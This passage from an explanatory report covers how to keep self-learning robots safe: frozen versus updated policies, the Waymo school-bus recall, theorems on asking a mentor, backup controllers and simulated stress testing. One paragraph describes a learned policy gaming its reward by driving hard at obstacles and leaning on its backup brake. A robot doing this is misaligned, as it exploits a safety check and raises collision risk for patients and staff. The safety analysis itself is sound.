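A *frozen policy* does not change after release. If its training was broad enough, the robot may handle situations that nobody prepared it for without learning in service.

Results from Physical Intelligence's next model support this view. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had the model fold shirts on a large two-armed robot, although its training data included no laundry tasks on that robot. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who controlled the robot remotely and had also never folded a shirt with it. Across the study, the model's success rate often exceeded 90% on familiar tasks and fell to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

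That is impressive adaptability, but a failure rate of 20% to 40% in new situations is high for a machine that nobody is watching, unless almost all the failures are harmless. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that, with so much training data, they can't be sure which tasks the model had never seen. Anyone testing how a robot responds to surprises has the same difficulty, because a good result may come from a similar example in the training data.

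π0.7 also relied on experience. The single general model matched the specialised π∗0.6 models partly because its training data included their attempts. When the team withheld data from robots' own attempts, it did worse on all the tasks compared. Its success is evidence that a robot can benefit from experience it never had itself. It is weaker evidence that a robot can stop learning from experience after release, since it may face a situation that no robot has encountered.

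An older study, *Fully autonomous real-world reinforcement learning with applications to mobile manipulation* (Orbik, Sun and colleagues, 2023), compared a hand-written controller for tidying a room with a robot that learned on the job. The controller was good at finding white balled-up socks, but a white-patterned carpet, which it wasn't designed to handle, made them harder for it to detect. The learning robot performed worse at first but eventually outperformed the controller. Current frozen policies are far less brittle than that controller, but a hospital would still want to know what conditions could make its robot fail in a similar way.

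### Stopping instead of adapting

Even if the delivery robot can't adapt, it can stay within its harm limit by halting whenever it is unsure, provided that it can detect its own uncertainty and that stopping is safe where it happens.

Freezing the robot's learning makes more work for people. Suppose the hospital installs a mirrored wall that confuses the robot's laser scanner, and the robot passes it 100 times a week. A frozen robot with a good fallback will stop every time and need a porter. It could keep full autonomy only if it could back away and take another route unaided, or if the hospital removed that corridor from its operating domain.

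If a robot stops where no staff can reach it, that may end the job. DFKI has developed an underwater vehicle as a step towards exploring the ocean that may lie beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, where human intervention would be impractical. A robot that stopped there at the first unexpected current would be safe, but it would be useless for exploration. The argument for learning in service is therefore much stronger for distant exploration than for a building full of staff.

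### Learning through the fleet

Developers can also use *gated updates*, in which they collect experience from many robots, train a new policy elsewhere, and install it only after testing it. This is compatible with full autonomy, because engineers who release software every month are not supervising the robot or standing by to take over. It also satisfies the learning condition over the robot's working life, though the robot doesn't improve between updates.

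Whether gated updates are quick enough depends on how often the hazard appears. Suppose *n* robots each meet a new hazard *r* times a day, and the developer needs *T* days to release a working update. The fleet will meet the hazard about *n* × *r* × *T* times before the update arrives. If each robot instead learns alone, and perfectly, from its first encounter, the fleet will eventually have *n* unprepared encounters, one per robot. Gated updates therefore cause fewer unprepared encounters when *r* × *T* is less than 1, that is, when the update arrives before a typical robot has met the hazard.

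If each of 100 delivery robots meets a hazard once in 200 days, a fleet with a 14-day gated update has about 7 unprepared encounters. If the robots learn separately in service, the fleet has 100, because each robot must meet the hazard once to learn from it. If each robot meets the hazard daily, the fleet has 1,400 unprepared encounters with the update and still 100 with separate learning. The gated update is therefore better for rare hazards, and learning in service is better for common ones. Many of the worst hazards are rare, and common ones are more likely to turn up in testing before release.

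Robots that share lessons immediately could do better than either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning while Deploying* that the cycle of collecting data, retraining and redeploying, which π∗0.6 used, adapts slowly. They had 16 two-armed robots restock groceries, brew tea and mix cocktails while a central computer trained one shared policy on their attempts and regularly sent back new versions. The policy succeeded 95% of the time on average over eight tasks, and training typically took only a few hours of robot time. But sharing spreads bad lessons just as fast, so if one robot learned something false about a staircase, the error would reach all 16.

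Updates can also damage skills that nobody was trying to change. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, trained general policies on many tasks and then tested them on others. Retraining the policy on its successful attempts did not prevent forgetting. Methods that also learned to estimate the value of each action prevented forgetting when the training tasks were varied enough, and improved performance on tasks outside the training set. The training method can therefore determine whether a robot loses some of its skill with lifts as it improves in corridors.

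Checks before deployment are meant to catch updates that make a robot worse. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) describes a four-legged inspection robot whose software can propose changes to its own memory, instructions, tools and task plans. Before a change is deployed, it needs an offline evaluation, a record of where it came from and a way to reverse it. Even with these checks, the paper calls for dedicated tests of how often such changes make the robot worse, and whether reversal works reliably, before robots in regular use are allowed to update themselves.

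The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument. Someone has to learn from the situations that designers missed, but it doesn't have to be the robot, and it doesn't have to happen while the robot is working. The robot must learn in service only when updates can't reach it in time, or when the lesson applies to just one machine or building. The hospital's mirrored wall may be such a case.

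### What happens to the test evidence

Any change to a policy raises doubts about whether earlier test results still apply. If the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips a week under a frozen policy, a year of service provides 52,000 trips of evidence about the policy it still runs. If the policy is updated every four weeks, the current version never has more than 4,000 trips of evidence. If the policy changes after every trip, each trip tests a slightly different policy.

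| | Frozen policy | Gated update | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gain | Behaviour stays as tested | The whole fleet benefits from one robot's mistake | The robot can adapt within hours or minutes, even to local conditions |
| Response to a new hazard | Whatever its training allows, or a safe fallback | The same until the next version arrives | Can improve after the first encounter |
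| Test evidence lost when the policy changes | None, as the policy doesn't change | Results for any behaviour the update might affect, until testers repeat them | Results for any behaviour the learning can reach, from the first change onwards |
| Test evidence that survives | All of it, while conditions stay the same | Results for parts the update can't affect, such as a separate emergency brake | Results for fixed limits and for the learning procedure itself |

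The frozen policy looks best in this comparison, but its evidence can also become outdated. If the hospital opens a new wing or buys taller beds, conditions will differ from those on last year's trips, and the robot's chance of a drastic mistake may change even though its policy hasn't.

Developers can't always tell which parts of a large network an update affects, so they may have to repeat most of the tests. If the robot keeps learning in service, the new results soon go out of date because the policy changes again. The approver therefore needs evidence that every policy the learning procedure could produce stays within the harm limit, which is far harder to obtain than evidence about one policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists changes caused by learning among the sources of irreversible harm and says that safety claims need evidence covering both learning and operating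 conditions.

A supplier's statement that the network is frozen may not be enough to place a robot in the first column. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes how robots can also keep what they learn outside the policy network, in memories, skills and programs, as with Ravie and colleagues' danger library. In *NavHarness* (2026), a navigation robot's success score across 36 houses was 80.5% when it consolidated its experience into long-term memory and 72.8% when it did not. If a memory changes how a robot responds to the same camera image, the robot's policy has changed, even though every number in the network is the same.

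A robot's memory can also mislead it. *LeMémoire* (2026) describes a system that adapts its plans to new loads, surfaces or motors by remembering recent movements, without changing the network. If the memory still holds movements from before a change, the robot may plan for the old conditions and act unsafely. The paper suggests clearing the memory when the robot's predictions start to go wrong, and keeping ordinary limits on force and workspace. A hospital should therefore ask what the robot stores between trips, and test it with memories that are full, empty or out of date.

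### Rules for systems that change

Regulators of aircraft and medical devices have faced the same choice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen afterwards, but not systems that keep learning in operation. A manufacturer can still retrain a model, but has to treat the new version as a change to the approved design.

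The US Food and Drug Administration allows more room for change through a *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into law in 2022 and the agency explained in guidance finalised in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can include automatic changes, and changes that differ from one hospital to another, so it can allow learning in service if the manufacturer sets the limits of that learning beforehand.

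A robot that only carries linen would not normally count as a medical device, but its hospital could borrow the idea. A plan might let the robot learn which lifts are slow and which corridors fill up at visiting time, but require new tests and a new approval for any change to its top speed or stopping distance. The approver could also give a robot that learns in service less autonomy than it gives a frozen one. Such a plan only partly suits the argument's first premise, because nobody can list in advance everything a robot will learn from unforeseen situations.

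### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a gated update can fall short. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. In September 2025, video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car going around a stopped bus as children got off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation in October. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

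Waymo finished installing new software remotely across its fleet by 17 November. In December it filed a recall, which here means a formal safety filing, covering 3,067 vehicles. The update did not fully solve the problem, as Austin's school district reported more violations afterward. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation.

The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off children, and Waymo declined. Temporarily restricting the operating domain in this way can protect people while developers find out whether an update works. It means fewer rides, but it doesn't require a correct diagnosis of the fault.

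The cars repeated an error that a human driver might have made once, but this doesn't show that they needed to learn in service. Designers had foreseen stopped school buses, which the traffic code covers. A robot that learns only from what it can sense can also miss this kind of mistake, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone may register no collision, skid or departure from its planned path. A danger library like Ravie and colleagues' would have had nothing to record. The school district and its cameras provided the evidence of the mistake, much as people had to label π∗0.6's failures.

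## Letting the robot learn without a drastic mistake

A robot that learns by trial and error finds out which actions are bad by taking some of them, so it may make a drastic mistake before learning to avoid it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates the conflict with a puzzle called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must take one of two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning rule can do better than guessing, so every method of learning safely depends on some extra knowledge or help.

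Most learning theory avoids the puzzle by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Either it can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity, or somebody resets it after each attempt. That is realistic for a simulated robot, but not for one operating on a patient's hip, where some mistakes are permanent.

### Why thorough exploration ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, worked out what happens without that assumption. Their agent chooses actions, receives observations and rewards, and can't rule out in advance any environment that a computer could simulate. The agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. This standard is weak in one respect, because a robot at the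 bottom of a stairwell still meets it if it does as well as any robot could from there.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent eventually destroys itself or loses every recognisable opportunity to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, as when a delivery robot is locked in a cupboard, where it can neither fall downstairs nor deliver anything.

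The proof relies on environments that the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent is a robot that has tried driving off a kerb nine times without benefit and never tries again. In one such environment, everything so far looks the same, but the tenth attempt brings maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again, and the same reasoning applies to the eleventh attempt. It will therefore try every course of action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt at one of these has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving shrinks towards zero as the attempts add up.

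The theorem assumes that the true environment never offers near-maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. It also puts no limit on how long the destruction takes, so it could come after a thousand years of service. And a hospital robot doesn't need to become optimal in every computable world. The result is therefore a reason to give up that goal, but it doesn't mean that every learning robot will wreck itself.

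Giving up the goal means missing some benefits. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 at each step or try a second action that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt would lower the expected value to 0.46 or less. A sensible agent then stops trying the second action, so it never finds out if the reward becomes available at step 200.

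Cohen and colleagues propose their own agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that its rate of handing over falls to zero and that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid, each square had a one in five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, handing over control on about 7% of steps. The guarantee doesn't make Mentee safe overall, because Mentee can still generalise badly and destroy itself while acting on its own judgement.

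### Learning from a mentor's answers

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, made avoiding catastrophe the objective itself. On each of *T* steps, the agent receives an input *x*ₜ, which describes its situation. It then chooses an action *y*ₜ or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, as with a run of deliveries. The agent's regret compares its product with the mentor's:

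R = Π μₜ(*x*ₜ, πᵐ(*x*ₜ)) − Π μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

Here πᵐ is the mentor's policy. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a year and the robot has a 99.5% chance, the regret is 0.004. Standard theory adds up the payoffs and requires only that the average regret per step shrink to zero. A robot could meet that standard while injuring people forever, as long as the injuries became rarer. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to approach zero as *T* grows.

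The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether an accident happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs a way to apply an answer in a new situation. For this, the model assumes *local generalisation*:

|μₜ(*x*, πᵐ(*x*)) − μₜ(*x*, πᵐ(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The left side is the change in safety when the agent is in situation *x* but uses the mentor's action for situation *x*′. It is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. Suppose *L* is 0.01 per metre and a technician has shown the robot how to pass a bed 1 metre from the wall. If the next bed is 1.2 metres from the wall, the same manoeuvre adds at most 0.002 to the chance of catastrophe.

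Local generalisation isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent's questions become rare as *T* grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

Their construction spreads a small risk across many situations. Suppose each situation is a point on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and learning which one doesn't help in any other section. The wrong action has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe at the middle of a section, falling to zero at the edges, so the average is 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly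 *e*^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem applies when the mentor's behaviour has more of a pattern, in that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is learnable in the ordinary sense. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are spread out enough that an adversary can't keep picking the hardest ones. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is nearer than d metres", with one rule for each distance d, has a VC dimension of 1. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

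Under either condition, the regret and the rate of asking the mentor fall to zero as *T* grows. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random moments and whenever the current situation is too far from every situation in which the mentor gave the action the algorithm is about to take. The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits how much danger each one adds.

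The robot may ask for help less often only very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the proven upper limit on the share of steps on which it asks shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of steps. Halving that limit takes 64 times as many steps when *n* is 1, and about 4 trillion times as many when *n* is 10. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* reduces the second figure to about 4 million, and also covers agents that must earn reward and whose actions affect which situations they meet later. These are upper limits, so a real robot might need to ask far less often, but the paper describes the algorithm as not ready for practical use.

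### What a real mentor can provide

In these models the mentor always answers before the agent acts. A delivery robot can wait in a corridor for an answer, but it can't wait when a child runs out in front of it. At three in the morning there may be nobody to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025) add in *Learning When Not to Learn* that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows.

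Asking for help also conflicts with full autonomy, because a technician has to be ready to answer. The theorems don't eliminate this need, since the total number of questions can keep growing even as the rate of asking approaches zero. They describe a supervised apprenticeship much better than a robot working alone.

The guarantee is less useful when the mentor is less competent. Regret measures the gap between the agent and the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor can have no regret and still be dangerous. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a job has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for it at all. They also assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, but a technician may answer differently at the end of a night shift.

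In the simulations of *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), a mistaken expert who often picked wrong actions at random gave the learner no advantage in the worst case. An adversarial expert who seldom told the truth left the learner worse off than if it had known nothing. A hospital's own staff could do similar damage by giving a robot wrong instructions, even if they meant no harm.

A mentor only needs to know a safe action, even if they can't recognise every danger. This matters because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and might not recognise the danger if they saw it. A method that Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2018 requires more of the human, who must block catastrophic actions during training until a second network has learned to block them too. If the human fails to recognise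 a danger, the network has no example of it to learn from.

Similarity may be the hardest assumption to satisfy. A robot two centimetres short of a stair edge has nearly the same coordinates as one two centimetres past it, but rolling forward is far more dangerous for one than the other. The assumption can still hold if the robot represents a drop ahead as a large difference between situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the agent a perfect measure of the distance between situations, and acknowledges that reliably detecting unfamiliar ones remains a major open problem.

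### Pessimism and staying put

An agent can also be pessimistic about anything new. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a reward of −*L* is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from a new plan and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below. For example, if it expects a reward of 1 unless a disaster brings a permanent −99, it hands over control once it puts the chance of disaster at 2%. If the feared reward is −9,999, the threshold is 0.02%.

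Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and that its own plans never cause a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has caused it before. But if a technician has once driven the robot down a ramp too fast, the theorem no longer rules out the robot doing the same. The agent is also an idealisation, because it weighs every computable explanation of its experience, which no real computer can do.

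Without a mentor, the robot may still be able to stay put. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that either follows an existing policy or abstains, much like a robot with a safe fallback. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in familiar conditions, and similar situations have similar results.

Mathematical proofs show that an agent that always acts on the first step, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret when very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also show that if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can learn safely whether acting would help, so the best strategy is to abstain every time. One algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar conditions, and stops acting in any part of it where results have shown harm. Its average regret per step approaches zero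 over time.

A hospital robot learns nothing by abstaining. If it stops at every mirrored wall, it will never find out that it could have passed. The guarantee also weakens rapidly as more numbers are needed to describe each situation. It assumes that the mix of situations stays the same, though a new wing would change it, and, most importantly, that stopping is always safe.

### Asking when confidence is low

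Engineers were building robots that ask for help well before these theorems. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, had an agent learn from a teacher's demonstrations and make two checks before each action:

1. It measures the distance from its current situation to the nearest one that the teacher has demonstrated. The limit is three times the average distance between neighbouring demonstrations.
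2. It compares its confidence in the chosen action with a threshold. To set the threshold, the algorithm tests the policy on demonstrations held back from training and averages the confidence of its wrong answers.

If either check fails, the agent pauses, asks for a demonstration and retrains on it. The method needs a fixed list of actions, a teacher who knows the task and a setting in which the agent can safely pause. The confidence threshold is the average confidence of the agent's wrong answers, so unless those all had the same confidence, some were above the threshold, and similar mistakes will pass the confidence check.

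Chernova and Veloso tested the method in a driving simulator. The agent drove at 60 miles an hour among cars doing 20 to 40, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right.

| How the agent got demonstrations | Number of demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose them in advance | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent asked, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
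| Agent asked, with several adjusted thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes afterwards | 547 | 0% |
| Agent asked and teacher corrected | 703 | 0% |

Agents that relied only on asking became confident and stopped asking while they were still hitting other cars. The teacher had to see those mistakes to correct them. Asking made training safer, since the agent that combined asking with corrections had 188 collisions while learning, compared with 278 for the one that relied on corrections alone, but 188 collisions would be a disaster on a real road. The 0% scores are also weak evidence, because the final test covered little more than three minutes of driving at the simulator's normal speed.

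Chernova and Veloso suggest keeping the checks running after the policy is frozen, so that the robot can report unfamiliar situations and faulty sensors. A delivery robot with a frozen policy could then stop in these cases without changing what it has learned.

A newer method adjusts the confidence scores so that they correspond to a known error rate. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) starts with a robot policy that proposes several movements. A second model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. The vision-language model then picks the description that best fits the instruction, or "none of the above".

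Vision-language models are often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues first test their model on tasks for which people have marked the right answers. They use its scores to calculate how unlikely an answer must be before the robot can discard it. In use, the robot discards the unlikely answers and acts if only one movement remains. If several remain, it asks a question, such as whether the user meant the left or the right. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, the method did 30% better than earlier ones that relied on the model's scores.

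The technique behind this, conformal prediction, guarantees that the right answer remains among the robot's options in at least a chosen share of tasks, 1 − ε. The guarantee requires the marked examples to come from the same conditions as the robot's later work, so it no longer holds if the hospital changes. It also counts all errors equally, however much harm they do.

A strict harm limit would require a very large number of marked examples for calibration. For an error rate of ε, conformal prediction needs at least 1/ε − 1 marked examples before it can rule anything out. That is 19 examples for an error rate of 5% and 999,999 for one in a million.

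Other recent work concentrates on warnings for vision-language-action models. *SAFE* (2025) and *SAFECAST* (2026) are methods for detecting failures, while *INSIGHT* (2025) generates triggers for asking for help. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a hospital robot's deliveries would end in a drastic mistake, and that a detector warns in time to prevent 95% of these but also gives false alarms on 1% of the other deliveries. The risk falls to 1 in 200,000, but there are about 100 false alarms for every real one, and staff might soon start ignoring the alarms.

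### Estimating its own competence

Confidence in the next action says little about whether the robot should have accepted the job. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, want a robot to judge this for itself against a standard that a person sets. Their framework has five parts:

- the results the robot expects
- the quality of its planning software
- the quality of its model of the world
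- how well its goals match what the user wants
- its past experience with similar tasks

The robot estimates its results by simulating the job many times and comparing the outcomes with the standard. Suppose the standard is delivery within ten minutes without a collision. If 990 of 1,000 simulated trips meet it, the robot can report high confidence. If only 600 do, it can decline the job before leaving the pharmacy, which is much safer than discovering the problem during the trip.

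Israelsen and colleagues worked out in detail how to calculate only the first two parts, and discussed the other three as harder problems. This is a serious gap because the first part depends on the third. If the robot's model leaves out wet floors, its simulated trips will go well even on days when wet floors make real trips fail. A robot with a bad model could be incompetent and still report high confidence, so the hospital should compare the robot's predictions with real results before relying on them.

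### Learning under a constraint

Constrained learning puts the harm limit into the learning problem. The robot looks for a policy that earns the most expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit *d*:

maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

Suppose the cost *c* is 1 for a drastic mistake and 0 otherwise, and a drastic mistake ends the job. The expected cost is then the chance of a drastic mistake per job, and *d* is the harm limit.

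When engineers know which actions are dangerous, they can forbid them, for example by setting a speed limit or mapping areas the robot may not enter. The robot then doesn't have to discover those dangers itself. The method fails when the engineers leave out a danger.

When the danger is unknown, a common training method subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward for each unit of cost and raises the penalty if the average cost goes above the limit *d*. The robot may break the limit many times before the penalty is high enough to prevent it. This is tolerable in a simulator, but a robot in a ward has to stay within the limit from the first day.

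Some methods guarantee that a robot can learn without a drastic mistake. Plaut and colleagues describe two that keep the agent within constraints it doesn't know at the start. Both assume that the agent begins with a policy that satisfies the constraints with room to spare, that it observes the safety costs, and that somebody periodically resets it. According to Liaw and Plaut, methods like these usually also assume a limit on how much harm each step can do. With that limit, the room to spare allows some risky exploration.

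A strict harm limit leaves a robot little room to experiment. Suppose the limit is one drastic mistake in a million jobs, the robot's starting policy causes one in two million, and nobody can rule out that an untested manoeuvre would always cause one. The robot can then try the manoeuvre only about once in two million jobs, or once every 38 years at 1,000 jobs a week. For it to learn faster within the limit, somebody would need evidence that the manoeuvre is less dangerous than this worst case.

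### A simple controller that takes over

Engineers can also let the robot learn freely and keep a second controller ready to take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version of this arrangement, Simplex, in 2001. A complicated controller, which could be a learned policy, normally runs the machine. The backup can do little more than bring the machine to a safe state, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor switches to the backup while it can still prevent harm.

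For a delivery robot, the simple controller could be a brake. At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, the robot's stopping distance is:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres to stop. The monitor must brake before a stationary obstacle is nearer than that, whatever action the learned policy selects. Engineers can check this rule without understanding the policy.

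The braking rule depends on accurate information about the floor and the people on it. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the robot needs 1.8 metres to stop and hits an obstacle it would have missed on a dry floor. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.2 seconds it takes to stop on a dry floor, so the monitor has to brake when they are 2.85 metres apart. If someone steps out from behind a bed 1 metre away, the robot can't stop in time, so it must already be moving slowly wherever someone could be hidden. Delays make this harder because, as *Physical AI* notes, the surroundings keep changing while the robot computes its response.

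A backup controller has worked in a far more demanding setting, although there it takes over from a person. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used automatic ground collision avoidance on its F-16 fighters. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It has saved more than ten pilots. An F-16 can nearly always reach safety by climbing, but a robot carrying a patient down a ramp may have no equivalent move.

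The learned policy can also learn to depend on its backup. If the robot earns rewards for fast deliveries and loses nothing when the brake takes over, it may learn to drive hard at every obstacle and let the brake stop it. It would then use the brake thousands of times, giving any flaw in the brake many more chances to cause a collision. Engineers can discourage this by penalizing the robot each time the backup takes over.

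Of these methods, a backup controller is the best suited to a robot that keeps learning with nobody to ask. It needs no mentor, and tests of the controller remain valid when the robot's policy changes, provided that learning can't alter the controller, its monitor or the sensors they use. But it prevents only the harms engineers designed it to prevent, so a robot with a perfect brake could still deliver the wrong drug.

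## Testing learned behaviour in simulation

Before the robot works around patients, somebody has to look for the dangers that its backup brake doesn't cover. Doing this on the wards would be dangerous and very slow. A robot that does 1,000 jobs a week and makes one drastic mistake in a million jobs would work for about 19 years on average before its first drastic mistake. Computers can simulate a million deliveries far sooner, with no risk to anyone.

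A million safe runs may still prove very little, since a developer could have simulated the same empty corridor a million times. To turn simulated runs into justified confidence, the people testing the delivery robot could take seven steps:

1. Fix the operating domain, including how busy the corridors are at each hour.
2. List the hazards in it, such as stairwells, wet floors and people hidden behind beds.
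3. Generate scenarios that vary the layout, the movements of people and the errors of the robot's sensors.
4. Search for scenarios in which the robot makes a drastic mistake, and estimate how often they would occur.
5. Repair the policy, or narrow the operating domain.
6. Retest the robot on scenarios that played no part in the repair.
7. Run a sample of the same scenarios with a real robot and compare the results.

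If the real robot behaves differently from the simulated one, the testers have to correct the simulator and search for failures again. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers similar steps in order, from formulating the problem to finding failures and estimating their probability. It then covers formal methods and monitoring the system while it runs.

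The operating domain comes first because a failure rate means little without it. The same robot might hit somebody once in a million trips at night and once in 10,000 at visiting time.

### Searching for the most likely failure

A tester can search for any failure, search for the most likely failure, or estimate the overall probability of failure. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes using an "adversary" for all three tasks. The adversary is a program that chooses disturbances, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's next step. The probability of each disturbance comes from experts or real data. The adversary only has to run the robot's software, not inspect how it works, so this approach suits learned policies that nobody can interpret.

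Finding any failure is often too easy to be useful. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment. Their method therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure

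Here *x*ₜ is the disturbance and *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation at step *t*. Suppose a visitor steps out from behind a bed on 1 trip in 100, and the robot's camera has a 1 in 10 chance of missing the visitor in each frame. The probability that a visitor steps out and the camera misses them in three consecutive frames is 1 in 100,000. If the only other possible accident is a brake failure at the top of the stairs, with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the search should return the sequence with the visitor.

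The adversary learns by trial and error. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. At the end of the run, it receives a bonus for a failure or a penalty equal to the distance by which the robot missed one. The penalty helps the adversary improve before it has caused any failures, since missing a patient by 10 centimetres brings a smaller penalty than missing by 2 metres.

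Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. A hospital could use this version in gated updates to search for accidents that the new policy causes and the old one would have avoided.

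In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the search often produced accidents no driver could have avoided and kept rediscovering the same types. They found a wider range of failures when they built knowledge of driving into the search. For the delivery robot, testers might reward the search only for collisions that the robot had time to prevent.

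Searching for failures in a detailed simulator also takes a lot of computation. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) used a fast, crude simulator to guide the search in a detailed one. Their method needed significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than a search run entirely in it.

The robot may still be dangerous even if the search finds no failures. Lee and colleagues note that such searches generally can't prove that no failures exist. Formal verification can prove this for a mathematical model of the system, but checking every possibility becomes impractical for large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or check only part of it.

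The total risk can also be much higher than the risk of the most likely accident. If 10,000 different accidents each had a probability of 1 in 100 million, one or another of them would happen ten times as often as the accident with the visitor, even though each is a thousand times less likely.

### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

The simplest way to estimate the total risk is to run ordinary scenarios and count the failures. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of runs this takes, where *p* is the probability of failure and ε is the acceptable relative error:

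*N* ≈ 1 / (*p* × ε²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes 1 / (0.000001 × 0.1²), or 100 million, simulation runs. About 100 of them would end in failure, and the rest would add little information about how failures happen.

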